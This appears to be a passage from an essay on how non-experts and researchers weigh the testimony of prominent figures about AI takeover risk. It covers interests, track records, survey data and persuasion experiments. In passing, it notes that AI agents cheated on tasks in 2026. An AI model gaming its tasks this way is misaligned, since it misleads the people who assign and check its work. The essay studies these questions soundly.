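Some speakers gave warnings that went against their own interests. Hinton and Bengio cast doubt on the work that had made them famous, and Christiano asked OpenAI to stop training bigger models while he was on the board of its foundation. These warnings are hard to explain as marketing. But the speakers' interests were mixed. Hinton had already left Google, so he had less to lose than a current employee. Christiano has spent much of his career on AI safety, which becomes more important if he is right.

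People who study AI risk for a living also have an interest in others taking it seriously. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject the idea that safety research is a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off if the problem turned out to be easy. That is true, but researchers whose grants ended would still be worse off.

Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole field, because agreement among colleagues then does not guard against it. Most machine learning researchers would prefer their work to be safe. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. In Field's survey, experts rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Each group leaned the way its interests would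 suggest, but people also choose their jobs partly because of what they already believe. The industry and safety groups were also small, with about 18 and 10 people.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Today only specialists can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether they were right. People who are repeatedly right about such things must know something, even if outsiders can't follow their methods.

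Several eminent sceptics underestimated the speed of AI progress, and so did Hinton with his forecast of 2070 at the earliest. Bostrom overestimated it when he pictured AI passing through the human range in a few moments. Russell has done better: he predicted in 2017 that machines would learn to read, and the agents that cheated on tasks in 2026 behaved much as his argument about objectives would suggest.

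Correct predictions about AI's abilities or small failures are only indirect evidence that a speaker is right about a takeover, and forecasts of a takeover are hard to score. The probability of a safe year is 0.9 if Christiano is right that the risk for the coming year is about 10 per cent, and 0.99 if the risk is 1 per cent. A safe year should therefore change the odds between the two estimates by a factor of only 1.1. A takeover would be stronger evidence for his estimate, but it would come too late to be useful.

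Levy doubts that any of Goldman's tests can help a listener who has no idea whom to trust. He argues that people use the tests to extend the trust they already have. Someone who respects Oxford will extend that respect to Bostrom, while someone who thinks transhumanists are cranks may distrust him because of the same career. Levy's point is convincing for credentials and agreement, but less so for track records, because people who trust different speakers can still agree that a forecast missed its date, although they can choose which forecasts to remember.

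### Researchers who can check for themselves

Goldman treats experts judging other experts as a separate problem, because they can use their own opinions about the subject. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls judging this way "direct calibration". It can work against a famous speaker. A machine learning researcher who was sure that the worry about AI was silly could take Hinton's warning as a sign that Hinton had lost his judgment.

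Once researchers have checked an argument, who made it should matter much less. Anyone who has followed each step of the off-switch theorem's proof has almost no more reason to believe it after learning that Russell does. His opinion is still useful on questions that need judgment, such as whether the theorem's assumptions will fit real machines. Levy also notes that a peer's agreement is some evidence that you have not made a mistake.

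A speaker's standing can nevertheless be a good reason to read the argument. Suppose a researcher gives a claim a 5 per cent chance of being true and Russell's support doubles the odds. The researcher should now give it about 9.5 per cent and still disbelieve it. But the argument is still worth an afternoon's reading if the claim would be important if true. Ballantyne makes a similar distinction when he says that people can legitimately investigate questions on which they should not hold confident opinions.

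In Field's survey of AI experts, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (His abstract says that 21 per cent had heard of it, but his detailed results imply at least 37 per cent.) These experts are competent, yet 43 per cent of them knew no more than the name of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning. They could check the technical claims about AI risk, but many had not yet done so.

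### Source credibility in experiments

Psychologists have found that listeners rely on a speaker's expertise mainly when they have little reason to think hard about the argument. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal to require final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. They told half the students that the change might come the following year, and the others that it might come in ten years. They attributed the proposal either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school, and supported it with either strong or weak arguments. The table gives the students' average support for the exam, in standardised units.

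| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, from the school class | 0.61 | -0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | -0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, from the school class | -0.58 | -0.64 |

When the exam was ten years away, the expert source raised support by about 0.7 on average, and strong arguments raised it by 0.3. When the exam might affect the students, the expert source raised support by about 0.1, and strong arguments raised it by 1.1.

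The parallel with AI is quite close, because Petty and colleagues changed how much the issue mattered to the students by changing only the date. Viewers in 2015 who thought superintelligence was many decades away had little personal stake in it, so they may have paid more attention to Bostrom's Oxford post than to his reasoning. People had more reason to examine the arguments as AI began to affect their own work.

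*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of results from similar experiments, with about 4,500 participants. Among people who knew little about a subject and had no opinion on it, a credible source was 0.75 standard deviations more persuasive than one without credibility, so the average person who heard the credible source was more persuaded than about 77 per cent of those who heard the other. Among people who knew a lot and already had an opinion, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations, which corresponds to 59 per cent.

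Machine learning researchers who have made up their minds about AI risk belong in the second group. The difference between two actual speakers would probably be even smaller, because these experiments compared credible sources with sources that had little or no credibility, and Harris and Russell are closer in credibility than a Princeton professor and a school class. The results also fit the Harvard event, where Kestin and Soares found that newcomers became more worried but self-described experts did not. But everyone there heard the same speaker, so the event can't show how much his standing mattered.

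The effect of credibility also fades. In the group with little knowledge and no opinion, it fell from 0.75 to 0.35 when researchers asked again, typically about two weeks later. Chaiken (1980) likewise found some evidence that opinions last longer when people base them on a message's content rather than its source. A researcher who became concerned in May 2023 because of Hinton's reputation might have lost much of that concern by June unless the argument also made sense to them.

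### Respectability and celebrity

Eminent speakers may have helped most by making AI risk a respectable subject among academics, who had associated it with cranks. Doctoral students need a supervisor, reviewers and eventually an employer, and any of these may hold an odd topic against them. After Russell began working on the problem, a student could point out that someone who had written the standard textbook thought it worth studying. A supervisor could then accept the topic as reasonable without agreeing with Russell about the danger. Even if the danger is small, researchers are more likely to find that out if able young people can study it without ruining their careers.

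The history fits this account, since alignment research became a regular part of the main conferences in the years after the January 2015 open letter. But money and rapid progress in AI would also have attracted young researchers, and nobody has measured how much the famous names contributed.

Celebrity also had a drawback, since it helps most with people who care little about the subject. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students magazine advertisements endorsed by sports stars or ordinary people, and the stars made more difference to students who had little interest in the product. Engineers were very interested in AI, and some were irritated to hear about it from Hawking and Musk. Khatchadourian adds that the dispute took place on blogs and in the popular press, where both sides were caricatured. A researcher who first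 saw Bostrom's argument under a headline about killer robots had some reason not to read further.

The researchers seem to have objected to famous people who had done no work in AI. Fame alone probably didn't bother them, since Russell was famous too and most researchers who read his argument in 2016 thought the problem was at least moderately important. But Musk's support would count against Bostrom's argument only if Musk were more likely to endorse a false claim than a true one.
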